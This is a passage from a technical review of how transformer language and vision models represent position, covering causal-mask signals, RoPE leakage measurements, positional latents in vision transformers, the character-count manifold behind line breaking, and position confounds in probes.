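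The signal becomes less precise along the text, because the gap between neighbouring positions is

1/t − 1/(t + 1) = 1/(t(t + 1)).

The gap in output between adjacent positions is 0.009 at positions 10 and 11 but only 0.000001 at positions 1,000 and 1,001, where a little noise would hide it. A head can separate distant positions better by giving the start token more weight. If the start token counts 1,000 times as much as any other token, the output is 1000/(999 + t), and the gap at position 1,000 grows to 0.00025. The gap at position 10 then shrinks from 0.009 to 0.001, so a model would need several heads to be precise at every position.

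Once the hidden states contain absolute position, later layers can compute relative position from it, as Kazemnejad and colleagues state in a second theorem. For example, if a query at position n contains the pair (−n, 1) and a key at position m contains (1, m), their inner product includes the term m − n.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may find different ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained decoders with 107 million parameters on tasks such as copying and addition, then compared their attention patterns. Models without positional encoding had patterns most similar to those of models that learn a bias for each range of distances, and least similar to those of models with an APE or RoPE. Trained models may therefore rely more on relative distance than on a stored count.

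*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) gives another reason for doubt, based on small models trained on sequences with a positional bias at the beginning or the end. Models with only a causal mask learned the bias at the beginning but not the one at the end, while models with sinusoidal encoding or RoPE learned both. The paper concludes that the mask favours early positions and does not amount to a positional encoding. This may not hold for larger models, since Haviv and colleagues could locate tokens about as well in a 1.3-billion-parameter decoder without positional encoding as in one with a learned APE.

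### Nearby tokens average over the same past

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose a different signal, which needs no start token. Two neighbouring tokens attend to almost the same set of earlier tokens, so their hidden states become similar. In the simplest case, a head averages evenly over values that are perpendicular and equally long. The cosine similarity between its outputs at positions m and n, with m before n, is then

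√(m/n).

The similarity is 0.95 between positions 10 and 11 and 0.71 between positions 10 and 20. Here too, adjacent positions become harder to tell apart further into the text, and positions 1,000 and 1,001 have a similarity of 0.9995.

To test for the pattern in real networks, Zuo and colleagues compared a token with two earlier ones and measured how often the nearer one was more similar to it. The rate expected by chance is about 50%. In six-layer decoders trained on short tasks such as reversing a number, the rate was 48–58% for the input vectors, 80–95% after one layer and 96–98% after two, then fell to 76–85% in the last layer. In untrained networks, it stayed at 97% or more from the first layer on. The pattern therefore comes from the architecture, and training weakens it in the later layers.

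Chi and colleagues had earlier proposed that the variance of a hidden state's entries indicates its position, because averaging more vectors gives a shorter vector. In the simple case above, the output at position t has a length proportional to 1/√t. Zuo and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes to predict position from this variance, from the hidden state itself, or from its similarity to the last token's hidden state. Similarity gave the best predictions in nearly all layers. The models solved their tasks almost perfectly even though neither similarity nor variance reliably gave the exact position, so they probably also use other signals.

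In the untrained networks, the probe that read the hidden state itself did worst. Before training, position seems to lie mainly in how hidden states compare with one another, with no fixed direction representing it. A standard position probe would miss this information because it reads one hidden state at a time, but attention could use it because it compares hidden states.

All of these signals require the tokens to differ. If a text repeats one token, every value vector is the same, and so is any weighted average of them. The hidden states therefore stay identical across positions at every layer. RoPE and ALiBi don't change this, because they affect only the attention weights. Most large language models give the first token a very large share of attention, which researchers call an attention sink. Consistent with this analysis, *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that the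 sink disappeared in Mistral and Llama models when the input consisted of the first token repeated.

### How the mask reaches attention scores

The mask cannot change the scores in the first layer, because the model computes them before it applies the mask. But the mask affects the first layer's outputs, and through them it can change the scores in the second layer. *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a network with no learned weights, feed-forward steps or positional encoding. Each token's query, key and value are its hidden state, rescaled to length 1.

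Suppose the input vectors are perpendicular. After the first layer, the token at position i has a hidden state of length h(i), where

h(i)² = [(2e + i − 1)² + (i − 1)] / (e + i − 1)²,

and its second-layer score with an earlier token j is

2 / [(e + i − 1) h(i) h(j)].

Only h(j) depends on the key. The first token attends only to itself, so the layer adds a full copy of its vector and doubles the vector's length to 2. Later tokens add an average of different vectors, which is shorter, so the ninth token's vector has a length of 1.28. Rescaling to length 1 therefore shrinks the first token's vector more. The tenth token's score is 0.068 with the first token and 0.106 with the ninth, so the mask alone favours nearby tokens.

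The resulting pattern depends on absolute position as well as relative distance, since the score between neighbours is 0.106 at position 10 but 0.034 at position 50. Kim and colleagues found a similar but much stronger pattern in a trained decoder with 1.5 billion parameters and no positional encoding. That pattern depended mostly on the position of the key.

The same effect occurs in models with RoPE. The rotations make position affect attention scores only through the offset between tokens, provided the unrotated queries and keys don't vary with position. The causal mask makes them vary. Kim and colleagues found that the mask distorts RoPE's relative pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3 8B.

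### Absolute position in Llama, Qwen and Mistral

Ruscio and colleagues tried to measure how much absolute position affects attention in RoPE models, an effect they call leakage. For each attention head, they fitted two models to the scores s between tokens i and j:

baseline: s(i,j) = f(i − j) + error

full: s(i,j) = f(i − j) + a·i + b·j + error.

The function f has a separate free value for every offset, so the baseline can fit any pattern that depends only on offset. Leakage is the R² of the full model minus that of the baseline. Since j equals i minus the offset, f can absorb one of the two added terms. The full model therefore adds only a straight-line trend along the text and would miss an effect that rises and then falls.

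Ruscio and colleagues measured leakage on 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. The average per head was small, between 0.014 and 0.018, though one Mistral head reached 0.24. In Llama, leakage was about the same for random tokens as for real text. Leakage was concentrated at the start of the text, as the averages by query position show. The figures in brackets are the leakage that remained when the researchers removed the causal mask.

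| Query position | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 (0.114) | 0.254 (0.050) | 0.313 (0.161) |
| 5–11 | 0.080 (0.090) | 0.065 (0.015) | 0.070 (0.078) |
| 12–24 | 0.032 (0.036) | 0.027 (0.005) | 0.036 (0.033) |
| 25–49 | 0.016 (0.018) | 0.016 (0.003) | 0.017 (0.016) |
| 200–255 | 0.003 (0.001) | 0.003 (0.001) | 0.003 (0.001) |

Ruscio and colleagues attribute the leakage partly to the causal mask. The mask lets a query see more tokens later in the text, so the softmax divides by a sum with more terms. They estimate that the mask accounts for 80% of the leakage at the first five positions in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral. They attribute the rest to the residual stream, which carries position from layer to layer.

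The first token is part of the second source. It can attend only to itself, so its hidden state at every layer depends only on which token it is. In Llama and Mistral, it is always the start token, so its hidden state is the same in every text. This vector is also about 14 times as long as a typical hidden state. Later tokens can use it as a fixed reference. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced the start token's input vector in Llama with that of a random token, the leakage that remained without the mask fell by 40% at the first five positions.

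The residual-stream component does not seem to lie in a single direction. In the smallest Llama model, removing the direction that best predicts position cut leakage by only 3%. Switching off the heads that attend most to the first token cut it by 8%, while switching off the same number of random heads cut it by 17%.

It is also unclear whether the reference is the start token or the first position in the text. Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token to position 8, and a strong attention sink appeared there, so they tie sinks to the token. But in the smallest Llama model, position 0 kept a weaker sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the start token to the 16th position in Llama 2 7B, and the sink measure at the first position barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.92. Models that have no start token also form sinks at the first position. Both therefore matter, and a model can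 recognise the first position without a special token there.

### A problem with the leakage measure

Ruscio and colleagues say they fit their measure to the scores before the softmax. The softmax denominator cannot affect those scores in the same layer, because the model applies it only when turning scores into weights. If a head gives every token a score of 0, the scores do not depend on position, so their leakage is 0. But the weights are 1/(i + 1) for a query at position i, counting from 0, so they fall from 1 to 0.2 over the first five tokens and change little after that.

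The first layer is a clear test because its scores depend only on the input vectors and RoPE, so removing the mask should leave all of the leakage in place. Yet the paper reports that only about half remains in Mistral's first layer, and between 15% and 30% in every layer of Qwen. Perhaps the paper fitted the measure to the weights rather than the scores, which would also explain why the leakage is concentrated at the first few positions. If it did use the scores, something other than the denominator must explain the first-layer result.

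Kim and colleagues showed that the mask can affect attention scores in later layers. It does so through the outputs of earlier layers, which the residual stream carries. The mask and the residual stream are therefore parts of the same path, and assigning each a percentage of the effect has no clear meaning.

The reported shares are also inconsistent. Averaged over all heads, 35% of the leakage remains without the mask in Llama 3.2 3B, 9% in Qwen and 12% in Mistral. Within individual layers, the share is 50–70% in Llama, 15–30% in Qwen and 50–90% in Mistral. The overall share is a weighted average of the layers' shares, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. The two sets of figures must come from different data or different calculations.

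The researchers replaced the start token's input vector in a model without the causal mask, where the first token attends to the whole text and its hidden state is no longer fixed. The 40% figure may therefore not apply to the model in normal use. The finding that absolute position affects attention in RoPE models is better supported, because Kim and colleagues found the same by another method. How much each source contributes is still unknown.

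### A separate path for position

Some language models separate position from content by design. In multi-head latent attention, which the company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeek-V2 model to save memory, each layer compresses the hidden state x into a short vector c. The values and one part of each key come from c. The other part of the key comes directly from x, and RoPE rotates only this part. The score between tokens i and j is the sum of two terms:

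q₁·k₁ + q₂ᵀR(j − i)k₂,

where k₁ comes from c and k₂ from x.

S and colleagues tested whether c contains position in their small decoder, which compresses 512 dimensions to 128. At layer 12, their probe picked the right position range 37% of the time from the full hidden state and 22% of the time from c. The 22% is more than three times chance, and about half of the accuracy above chance survives the compression, although they describe the result as near chance and c as a pure content representation. A probe for whether a token refers to a character in the story lost no accuracy, scoring 95.5% on both vectors.

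The compression therefore weakens position information without removing it. This also affects later layers, because all values are computed from c, so any position information that attention copies between tokens has to pass through c. The result comes from one training run, with no comparison model that uses standard attention.

The rotated term can still mix position with content. For a single rotation plane it equals

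|q₂| |k₂| cos(θ(j − i) + φ),

where θ is the rotation per token and φ is the angle from the query to the key before rotation. Content determines φ, so it also shifts the distance at which the score is highest. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, argue that this mixing harms standard RoPE models. Their alternative removes it and did far better on a test that requires looking items up by position alone or by content alone. It also predicted text better in models with 124 million to 774 million parameters.

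### Stored and recomputed position in image models

Image models usually have no causal mask, so a RoPE model needs another way to find absolute position. Mannes and colleagues compared four vision transformers that use an APE, four that use RoPE, and one hybrid that uses both. All have 12 blocks, each a layer of attention plus a feed-forward network, and read a 14 × 14 grid of patches. They also compared one of the RoPE models with a fifth APE model trained with the same recipe. Both classify about 84.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. With patch contents shuffled, SSDC is 0.57 at the input of the APE model and 0.03 at the input of the RoPE model, which builds its spatial structure over the first few blocks.

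In the four main APE models, roughly 20 SAE latents carry much of the position signal, and they encode rows and columns separately. The supervised model has ten row latents and ten column latents, and nine in each set cover the grid in order. When Mannes and colleagues set the row latents to zero in the four models, R² for the row fell from 0.99 to between 0.14 and 0.52, while R² for the column stayed above 0.92. Removing the column latents had the opposite effect.

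Classification depends on the position encoded in these latents. Replacing a patch's latents with those from the same place in another image lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Moving latents between places in the same image lowered it by a further 24 to 31 points in the three models with a classifier, so the scrambled positions caused this additional loss. In one example, the prediction changed from a coffee pot to a water jug, although no pixel had changed.

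The latents contain only part of the position information. Mannes and colleagues zeroed them but added back the SAE's reconstruction error. An exact-position probe then recovered to between 57% and 93%, but SSDC stayed low and classification accuracy was still 16 to 22 points below normal. Reassigning the position vectors to random patches, which leaves exact position readable, cut the supervised model's accuracy from 81% to 29%. The classifier depends on neighbouring positions having similar codes, or at least on the particular codes it learned in training.

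The RoPE models have no comparable latents, but this is weak evidence because the SAEs distort RoPE hidden states more. Mannes and colleagues therefore switched off the rotations. Each head in the larger models has 16 rotation planes for rows and 16 for columns. With the row rotations off, a probe's accuracy at predicting the row dropped to chance in all four models, while column accuracy fell by at most 7 points.

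RoPE applies its rotations in every block, so later blocks can restore position information that earlier ones lacked. In one test, rotations were switched off in the first six blocks and left on in the rest. Before the last block, SSDC had recovered to between 0.50 and 0.71, on a scale where 0 is the score with no rotations anywhere and 1 is the intact model's score. APE models showed no such recovery after losing their position latents, because they add position vectors only once.

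The 50–71% figure is for similarity between patches, and less of the position that a probe can read comes back. When only the row or only the column rotations were turned off in the first six blocks, the probe for that coordinate regained 21–47% of its normal accuracy above the floor. Classification also remained well below normal.

| RoPE model | Intact accuracy | Rotations off in first six blocks | Rotations off in all blocks |
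|---|---|---|---|
| Base size | 84.6% | 70.5% | 38.8% |
| Base size, with a register | 83.9% | 56.3% | 29.5% |
| Small size | 81.3% | 48.7% | 24.0% |

A few heads rebuild much of the position information, and most of them restore mainly rows or mainly columns. When the first six blocks ran without rotations, switching off the most important one lowered accuracy by another 4 to 8 points. In the intact models, switching off the same head lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points.

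The models also differ in which blocks normally build position. In the base-size RoPE classifier, the last six blocks alone produced more of the final spatial structure (a score of 0.71) than the first six alone (0.48). In DINOv3, a newer model in the DINO family, the first six produced more (0.85, against 0.50 for the last six).

### The image border as an anchor

Rotations encode only the offset between patches, but probes can still read absolute rows and columns in RoPE models because the grid has borders. A patch in column 1 of a 14-column grid can attend up to 13 columns to the right and none to the left, while a patch in column 7 can attend 7 to the right and 6 to the left. A head that attends mostly to the patch to the left of the current one will therefore produce an unusual output at the left edge, and the next block can pass this signal inwards.

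Mannes and colleagues found the pattern this predicts. After four blocks, probes for the row and column were right 95–100% of the time for patches on the relevant edge but only 14–56% of the time at the centre. Accuracy fell steadily from edge to centre, much as the 1/t signal weakens further from the start of a text.

The class and register tokens could also serve as reference points, because RoPE does not rotate them. When patches could not attend to these tokens, accuracy at the edge was still 72–91%, so the border is enough to anchor position there. But the tokens also contribute, most strongly in DINOv3, where SSDC after four blocks fell from 0.95 to 0.19 without that attention.

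### When position is readable but accuracy falls

The hybrid model has both position vectors and rotations. The vectors mainly support the early blocks, and the rotations support the later ones. Without rotations, SSDC stayed close to the intact model's level for about six blocks, then fell to 0.09 before the last block, compared with 0.43 in the intact model. Without position vectors, SSDC started near zero and rose to 0.42.

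Switching off the rotations raised the accuracy of an exact-position probe after four blocks from 85.1% to 88.6%, but it lowered the model's ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%. A researcher who used only the probe would conclude that the model had kept its position information.

Accuracy may have dropped because attention lost the relative position information it needs, or because the heads work badly with queries and keys unlike those in training. In the RoPE models, Mannes and colleagues replaced the correct rotations with those of randomly reassigned positions, and this did about as much damage as removing the rotations. They take this as evidence that the missing position information caused the drop. However, random positions also produce combinations that were absent from training, so the test does not fully separate the two causes.

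### Late collapse is not universal

Mannes and colleagues also measured accuracy on exact position at every block of the four main APE models. They left the models intact but shuffled the patch contents. The accuracies were as follows.

| APE model | Input | After 2 blocks | After 5 | After 8 | After 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, larger dataset first | 100% | 100% | 71% | 27% | 8% |
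| Supervised, AugReg recipe | 100% | 100% | 94% | 67% | 35% |
| Supervised, sharpness-aware | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% | 91% |
| Original DINO | 69% | 97% | 84% | 73% | 69% |

The first model loses exact position even more completely than DINOv2 does in its last layers. The third model hardly loses it at all, although it has the same architecture and was also trained to classify labelled photographs. Its training used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM, unrelated to the segmentation model of the same name), which looks for weights whose error stays low when they change slightly.

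Depth, an APE and supervised training are therefore not enough to cause a late collapse. Other details of training must matter, but the three supervised models differ in both data and method, so comparing them does not isolate the cause. The comparison does weaken the idea that classifiers discard exact position because classification does not require it.

The figures for the original DINO are probably too low. Choosing the probe's stopping point differently raised accuracy after two blocks from 97% to 99.9%, so the model may keep exact position better than the table shows. By contrast, DINOv2's accuracy ends at about 20%.

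RoPE models start with a less precise code for position. After four blocks, the exact-position probe was right only 16–32% of the time, compared with 90–100% in the APE models. The RoPE text encoder's coordinate scores were also weak. RoPE models can still keep their coarser spatial structure in later blocks. In DINOv3, SSDC was 0.95 after four blocks and 0.85 after eleven.

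## What positional coordinates do models build for themselves?

Language models can build coordinates that no position-encoding scheme supplies. The best-studied example is the number of characters since the start of the current line. A model receives each token as an index into its vocabulary, so the input contains neither the token's length nor the layout of the page. Yet models learn to break lines in the right place when they continue text wrapped at a fixed width, such as old emails or court rulings.

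In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed Anthropic model, predicts line breaks. They removed the line breaks from prose and put them back at the last word boundary before a fixed width, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku usually predicted the breaks correctly. In their main example, the implied width is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model breaks the line. If the atomic number in the text is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model writes it on the same line.

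To do this, the model has to count the characters in the line, compare the count with the line width, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

### From token lengths to a character count

Haiku's input vectors already reflect how long each token is, presumably because training made this useful. Attention then adds up the lengths. Gurnee and colleagues give a simplified version with one head. The head gives each token since the last newline (the character that ends a line) a fixed weight α, and gives the newline the rest. The newline's value is zero, and every other token's value is a fixed direction multiplied by the token's length. The output along that direction is then

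α × (length of token 1 + length of token 2 + …).

With α = 0.05 and tokens of 4, 6, 4 and 6 characters, the output is 0.05 × (4 + 6 + 4 + 6) = 1, and the newline keeps a weight of 0.8. Because the newline absorbs the remaining weight, the head computes a sum rather than an average. No weight remains after 1/α tokens, which is 20 tokens in this example.

The real heads are less precise, and each covers a different part of the line. One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, it pushes the estimated character count towards 5–20. Once the newline is out of range, the head defaults to about 40 characters, or eight tokens of five characters each, and adjusts the estimate down if the tokens it attends to are short and up if they are long.

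Other heads switch at different distances from the newline. Together, the five most important heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Attention contributes about four times as much to the count as the feed-forward networks do.

### The count lies on a curve

A coordinate probe after the second layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but the model's representation of the count spans more than one direction. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, as one does for a positional basis, and found that six dimensions hold 95% of the variance of these averages. In the first three, the counts form a twisting curve like a helix, and in the next three the curve twists in a more complicated way.

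The model uses these dimensions. Removing them at one early layer greatly increased prediction error when the next token was a newline, but hardly affected other predictions. In the aluminum example, the researchers also intervened at three adjacent early layers on the last two tokens, replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the average for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they replaced only the six dimensions.

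The representation of the count also becomes more precise over the first four layers. In the first layer, the vectors for distant counts are still fairly similar, and each later layer narrows the range of counts that have similar vectors.

### Why the curve bends

A straight line needs only one dimension, but it crowds 150 counts together. Making the line longer is a problem because the model rescales hidden states before attention. Giving each count its own direction avoids the crowding but takes up 150 dimensions that the model could use for other things. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a rippled curve is a good compromise because it fits more length into a few dimensions.

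An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose no vector may lie further than 1 from the origin, and each dimension has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A line from −1 to 1 places the counts 0.013 apart. A circle that turns 1.8 degrees per character, and so stays open at the ends, places them 0.031 apart. For a rippled curve, we can combine three circles in six dimensions:

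p(t) = (cos θt, sin θt, cos 2θt, sin 2θt, cos 3θt, sin 3θt) / √3, with θ = 1.8 degrees.

Neighbouring counts on this curve are 0.068 apart. The table shows how easily a model could tell apart counts that differ by ten, such as 40 and 50. If two counts are a distance d apart, the chance of picking the wrong one is the chance that noise along the line between them exceeds d/2.

| Code | Dimensions | Distance between counts ten apart | Chance of confusing them |
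|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.13 | 25% |
| Circle | 2 | 0.31 | 6% |
| Three circles combined | 6 | 0.66 | 0.05% |
| One direction per count | 150 | 1.41 | almost 0 |

Six dimensions work nearly as well as 150 for this purpose, although there is still a 37% chance of confusing neighbouring counts. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Haiku, where probes for the exact count were typically off by five characters.

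The example also reproduces a side effect called ringing. The cosine similarity between the vectors for two counts falls from 1 to −0.44 when the counts are 42 characters apart, rises to 0.02 at 71 and falls again to −0.33 at 100. The vectors for distant counts could all be perpendicular in 150 dimensions, but in six, some must point partly away from each other and others come closer again. Similarities between Haiku's count vectors rise and fall in the same way.

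The compromise may not be why training produces this shape. Karkada and colleagues showed for months and years that wave-like curves can also follow from the statistics of the text, without any pressure to save dimensions. The geometry fits both explanations. Testing the compromise explanation would require models trained on the same text but with different numbers of spare dimensions.

### Comparing the count with the line width

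The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with a line width. Haiku stores the width of each finished line at its newline token, on a separate curve. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the hidden states, the vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. Attention heads that they call boundary heads rotate the two curves into alignment. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the similarity reaches almost 1 and is highest when the width is slightly larger than the count, so the head attends to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full.

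With the three circles above, rotating the query forward by e characters gives a count i and a width k the score

[cos θ(i + e − k) + cos 2θ(i + e − k) + cos 3θ(i + e − k)] / 3.

This is largest when k = i + e, so the same weights detect the approaching edge at any width. For previous-token heads, the GPT-2 helix has the same advantage over a straight line.

One boundary head can't distinguish every number of remaining characters, because its output peaks at one distance and falls on either side. In Haiku, one head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads in the same layer peak at different distances, and the sum of three heads' outputs separates all the values. This sum represents the number of characters remaining along a curve, with 92% of the variance in two dimensions. The representation can be simpler than that of the character count because it covers a smaller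 range.

About 90% of the way through the network, Haiku represents the space remaining on the line, r, and the length of the next word, n, in nearly perpendicular directions. It should break the line when n is greater than r, and a flat boundary is enough to separate the two cases. In the example, r is 8, so the model should break the line before "aluminum" (n = 10) but not before "tin" (n = 5), counting a space and a full stop with each word. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to averaged hidden states and tested it on ordinary text. It distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Part of the error comes from the model's uncertainty about the next word. The researchers did not work out how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words that take several tokens.

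### Making the model miscount

If this account is right, misdirecting the counting heads should make the model miscount. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend instead to the characters @@ in git diffs, which list changes to code. In these lists, @@ marks a place where it can make sense to start counting.

Inserting @@ into the aluminum text, without changing the length of the line, drew the heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had originally had a probability of 0.79. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most lowered the probability only moderately, and the line break usually remained the most likely next token. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code symbols such as }} and >>. Strings that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to lower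 the probability more.

The error also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter. It answered as if a line containing @@ began after the marker. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because they found the string by studying the heads and then predicted the error.

### The same curve in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), T-Tech looked for the curve in open-weight models. The team took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them at 150 characters and fitted a coordinate probe for the character count at every layer. The table gives the best layer for each model. The accuracy column shows how often the model's top prediction was a line break where one was due.

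| Model | Line-break accuracy | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia 160M | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% (family) | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (family) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

As in Haiku, the stronger models' average hidden states follow a smooth curve ordered by character count. But the curve is simpler, with three dimensions holding almost all the variance, and the layers where it is clearest come later than in Haiku. It is also less precise. Counts from 1 to 150 have a standard deviation of 43 characters, so an R² of 0.87 corresponds to a typical error of 16 characters, and an R² of 0.79 to 20. Some of the gap may come from the method, because T-Tech used one line width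 and Gurnee and colleagues used many.

A high probe score does not guarantee good line breaking. The two Pythia models have almost the same R², but the larger one is nearly twice as accurate. Gemma 3 4B has a low R² even though its family breaks lines well. To break lines well, a model needs the line width and the next word as well as the count. It may also store the count in a form that a single direction captures poorly.

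GPT-2, the most important exception for the question of raw position, has the clearest helix for token position but tracks character count least well. Its largest version gets 20% of line breaks right, compared with 64% for a Pythia model about a quarter of its size. T-Tech suspects that the training data explains this, since counting characters would not help a model trained on little wrapped text. GPT-2 is also the only model in the table with a learned APE, so the comparison does not rule out an effect of the position scheme.

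T-Tech reports that the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2. This probably reflects the 150-character lines in the test rather than a fixed cycle in the models, because PCA tends to describe a smooth curve with waves about as long as the range it covers. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that on lines of up to 300 characters, the curve in Llama 3.1 8B did not turn a second time in the same three dimensions. The share of variance explained by an ideal helix fell from 0.69 to 0.18.

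### Does the model need the helix?

Todd and colleagues also tested whether Llama uses the curve. Removing the curve's three main dimensions at layer 5 raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. Llama therefore relies on something in those dimensions, as Haiku does.

They then fine-tuned Llama in two ways, with a small set of extra weights in the first six layers. One version learned from the correct line breaks. The other was trained only to move its hidden states at layer 5 towards an ideal helix, without seeing the correct breaks. Over all widths up to 300, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 4.6 in the first version and 7.3 in the second, so a cleaner count evidently helps the model break lines.

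The exact shape seems to matter less. Training towards evenly spaced points on a straight line gave an error of 8.4, and training a linear probe's output to equal the count gave 7.9, which is 90% of the helix's improvement. However, these simpler targets constrain only one direction, so the hidden states could stay curved in the others. An ideal helix in three random dimensions also reduced the error, to 10.6, so some of the benefit does not depend on the dimensions that originally held the count.

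Copying the cleaned-up helix from either fine-tuned model into the original one lowered the error only from 13.5 to 12.9. Todd and colleagues conclude that the training also improved something besides the helix. Another possibility is that they copied the wrong three dimensions. They defined these with probes, and removing them from the original model did little harm on lines of up to 150 characters, while removing the three dimensions found with PCA did more. Later layers may read the count mainly from directions that the probes missed.

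### Tables, countdowns and other coordinates

Models build coordinates for other layouts too. In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found features that respond to a particular row or column of a Markdown table. In larger tables, the vectors for row and column numbers form rippled curves like the one for characters. Other features record how much space was left on a line when it ended. This helps the model predict the first word of the next line, because that word must have been too long to fit.

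Some coordinates track the distance remaining to a target. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) identifies a group of components in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct that compares the current position with a target length. The paper isolates these components in a task where the model writes a sentence of a fixed length that ends in a given word. The same components are active in other tasks, including some where the model must infer the target from context, and their geometry matches the comparison of count and width in Haiku. The model therefore seems to reuse one method for many kinds of length.

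Models do not always build a positional coordinate where one would be useful. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* that models copy long strings much as induction heads do, by matching the text they have just written. A model could instead copy a string exactly by keeping track of its place and looking up the token at the same place in the original. Matching is unreliable when stretches of the string repeat, and the three models tested with repetitive strings copied less accurately when more of the repetition was exact.

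Their alternative, 2D-RoPE, supplies the coordinate directly by applying the row-and-column RoPE of image models to text, with line breaks marking the rows. If the copy is on the line below the original, each token's source is always a fixed number of columns away. One-layer models using 2D-RoPE copied strings perfectly at up to 1,000 times the training length. Another version learns to assign the two coordinates itself, so it doesn't need line breaks.

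### Do these coordinates replace raw position?

Absolute position fades in many text models, and coordinates such as the character count appear in the same networks. The evidence so far does not show that these coordinates replace absolute position.

The coordinates that models build replace one another to some extent across layers. In Haiku, the character count forms in the first layers, the space remaining becomes available about a third of the way through, and the comparison with the next word comes later. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes recover the character count less well after layer 5. A constructed coordinate can thus fade with depth, as absolute position does, perhaps once later layers have used it.

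Models with RoPE may have little raw position information for a learned coordinate to replace. The counting heads need the number of tokens since the line began, which the rotations can supply. When a model stores absolute position, that information can coexist with the coordinates the model builds. In Lequeu and colleagues' two-stream encoder, one stream kept the token's place in the document while the other recorded its place in the sentence. An ordinary network has only one stream, however, and might behave differently.

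To show replacement, a researcher would first have to measure both coordinates on the same tokens at every layer. The text must have enough lines to tell them apart. In a text with n lines of equal width, a character's position in the text is the width times the number of finished lines, plus the count within the current line. These two parts are independent, so the correlation between the position and the count is

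(standard deviation of the count) / (standard deviation of the position) = 1/n.

On the first line, a token's position in the line is identical to its position in the text, so a probe trained to predict one will also predict the other. Over ten lines, the correlation between the two positions is only 0.1.

A fall in one score and a rise in the other would show only that the two changes coincide. Switching off the heads that build the count would give stronger evidence. Absolute position should then stay readable into later layers if the count replaces it, but fade at the same layer as before if the two merely coexist. Swapping each coordinate separately, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the count, would show which one the later layers still use.

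The experiment would work best on a model that both stores absolute position and breaks lines well. GPT-2 stores absolute position but doesn't break lines well, so the experiment probably requires training a decoder with learned absolute position embeddings on wrapped text.

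## How can position mislead a probe?

When a property varies with position, a probe can predict it from position alone. A good score then looks like evidence that the model has computed the property, even if it hasn't. Position also complicates comparisons between layers, because the way the model encodes it changes across layers.

Position can mislead a probe for scene depth, for example, which is the distance from the camera to whatever a patch shows. In most photographs, the ground near the camera is at the bottom of the frame and distant things are higher up. A probe given only a patch's row can therefore predict its distance fairly well.

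Materials scientists often segment a microscope image by marking a few pixels of each material and training a small classifier to label the rest. When Pawlowsky and colleagues did this for battery electrodes with DINOv2 features, the classifier missed some materials in the centre or at the bottom of the image. It had apparently learned partly from where the marked pixels were, as well as from what they showed. Setting the four most positional channels to zero hardly helped, and the R² for predicting coordinates from the features fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. Retraining the model with a two-dimensional form of ALiBi lowered it to −0.06 and made the segmentations much more even.

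### A position-only baseline

The simplest check is to measure how well position alone predicts the property, without a network. Suppose each image in a dataset has four rows of patches, with average distances of 5, 4, 3 and 2 metres from top to bottom. In each row, half the patches show an object 1 metre nearer than the row's average, and half show a gap 1 metre farther than it. A position-only baseline learns each row's average from the training images and predicts it for new ones.

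Always guessing 3.5 metres gives an average error of 1.25 metres, and the position-only baseline gives 1 metre. A probe with an average error of 0.8 metres improves on the constant guess by 36%, but on the position-only baseline by only 20%.

A probe can match the baseline without using position. For example, a probe might distinguish objects from gaps but have no information about rows, so it predicts 2.5 metres for every object and 4.5 metres for every gap. Its average error is also 1 metre. Two further tests distinguish it from a probe that uses position. One turns the images upside down, and the other correlates predictions with true distances within each row.

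| What the prediction uses | Error | Error on upside-down images | Correlation within a row |
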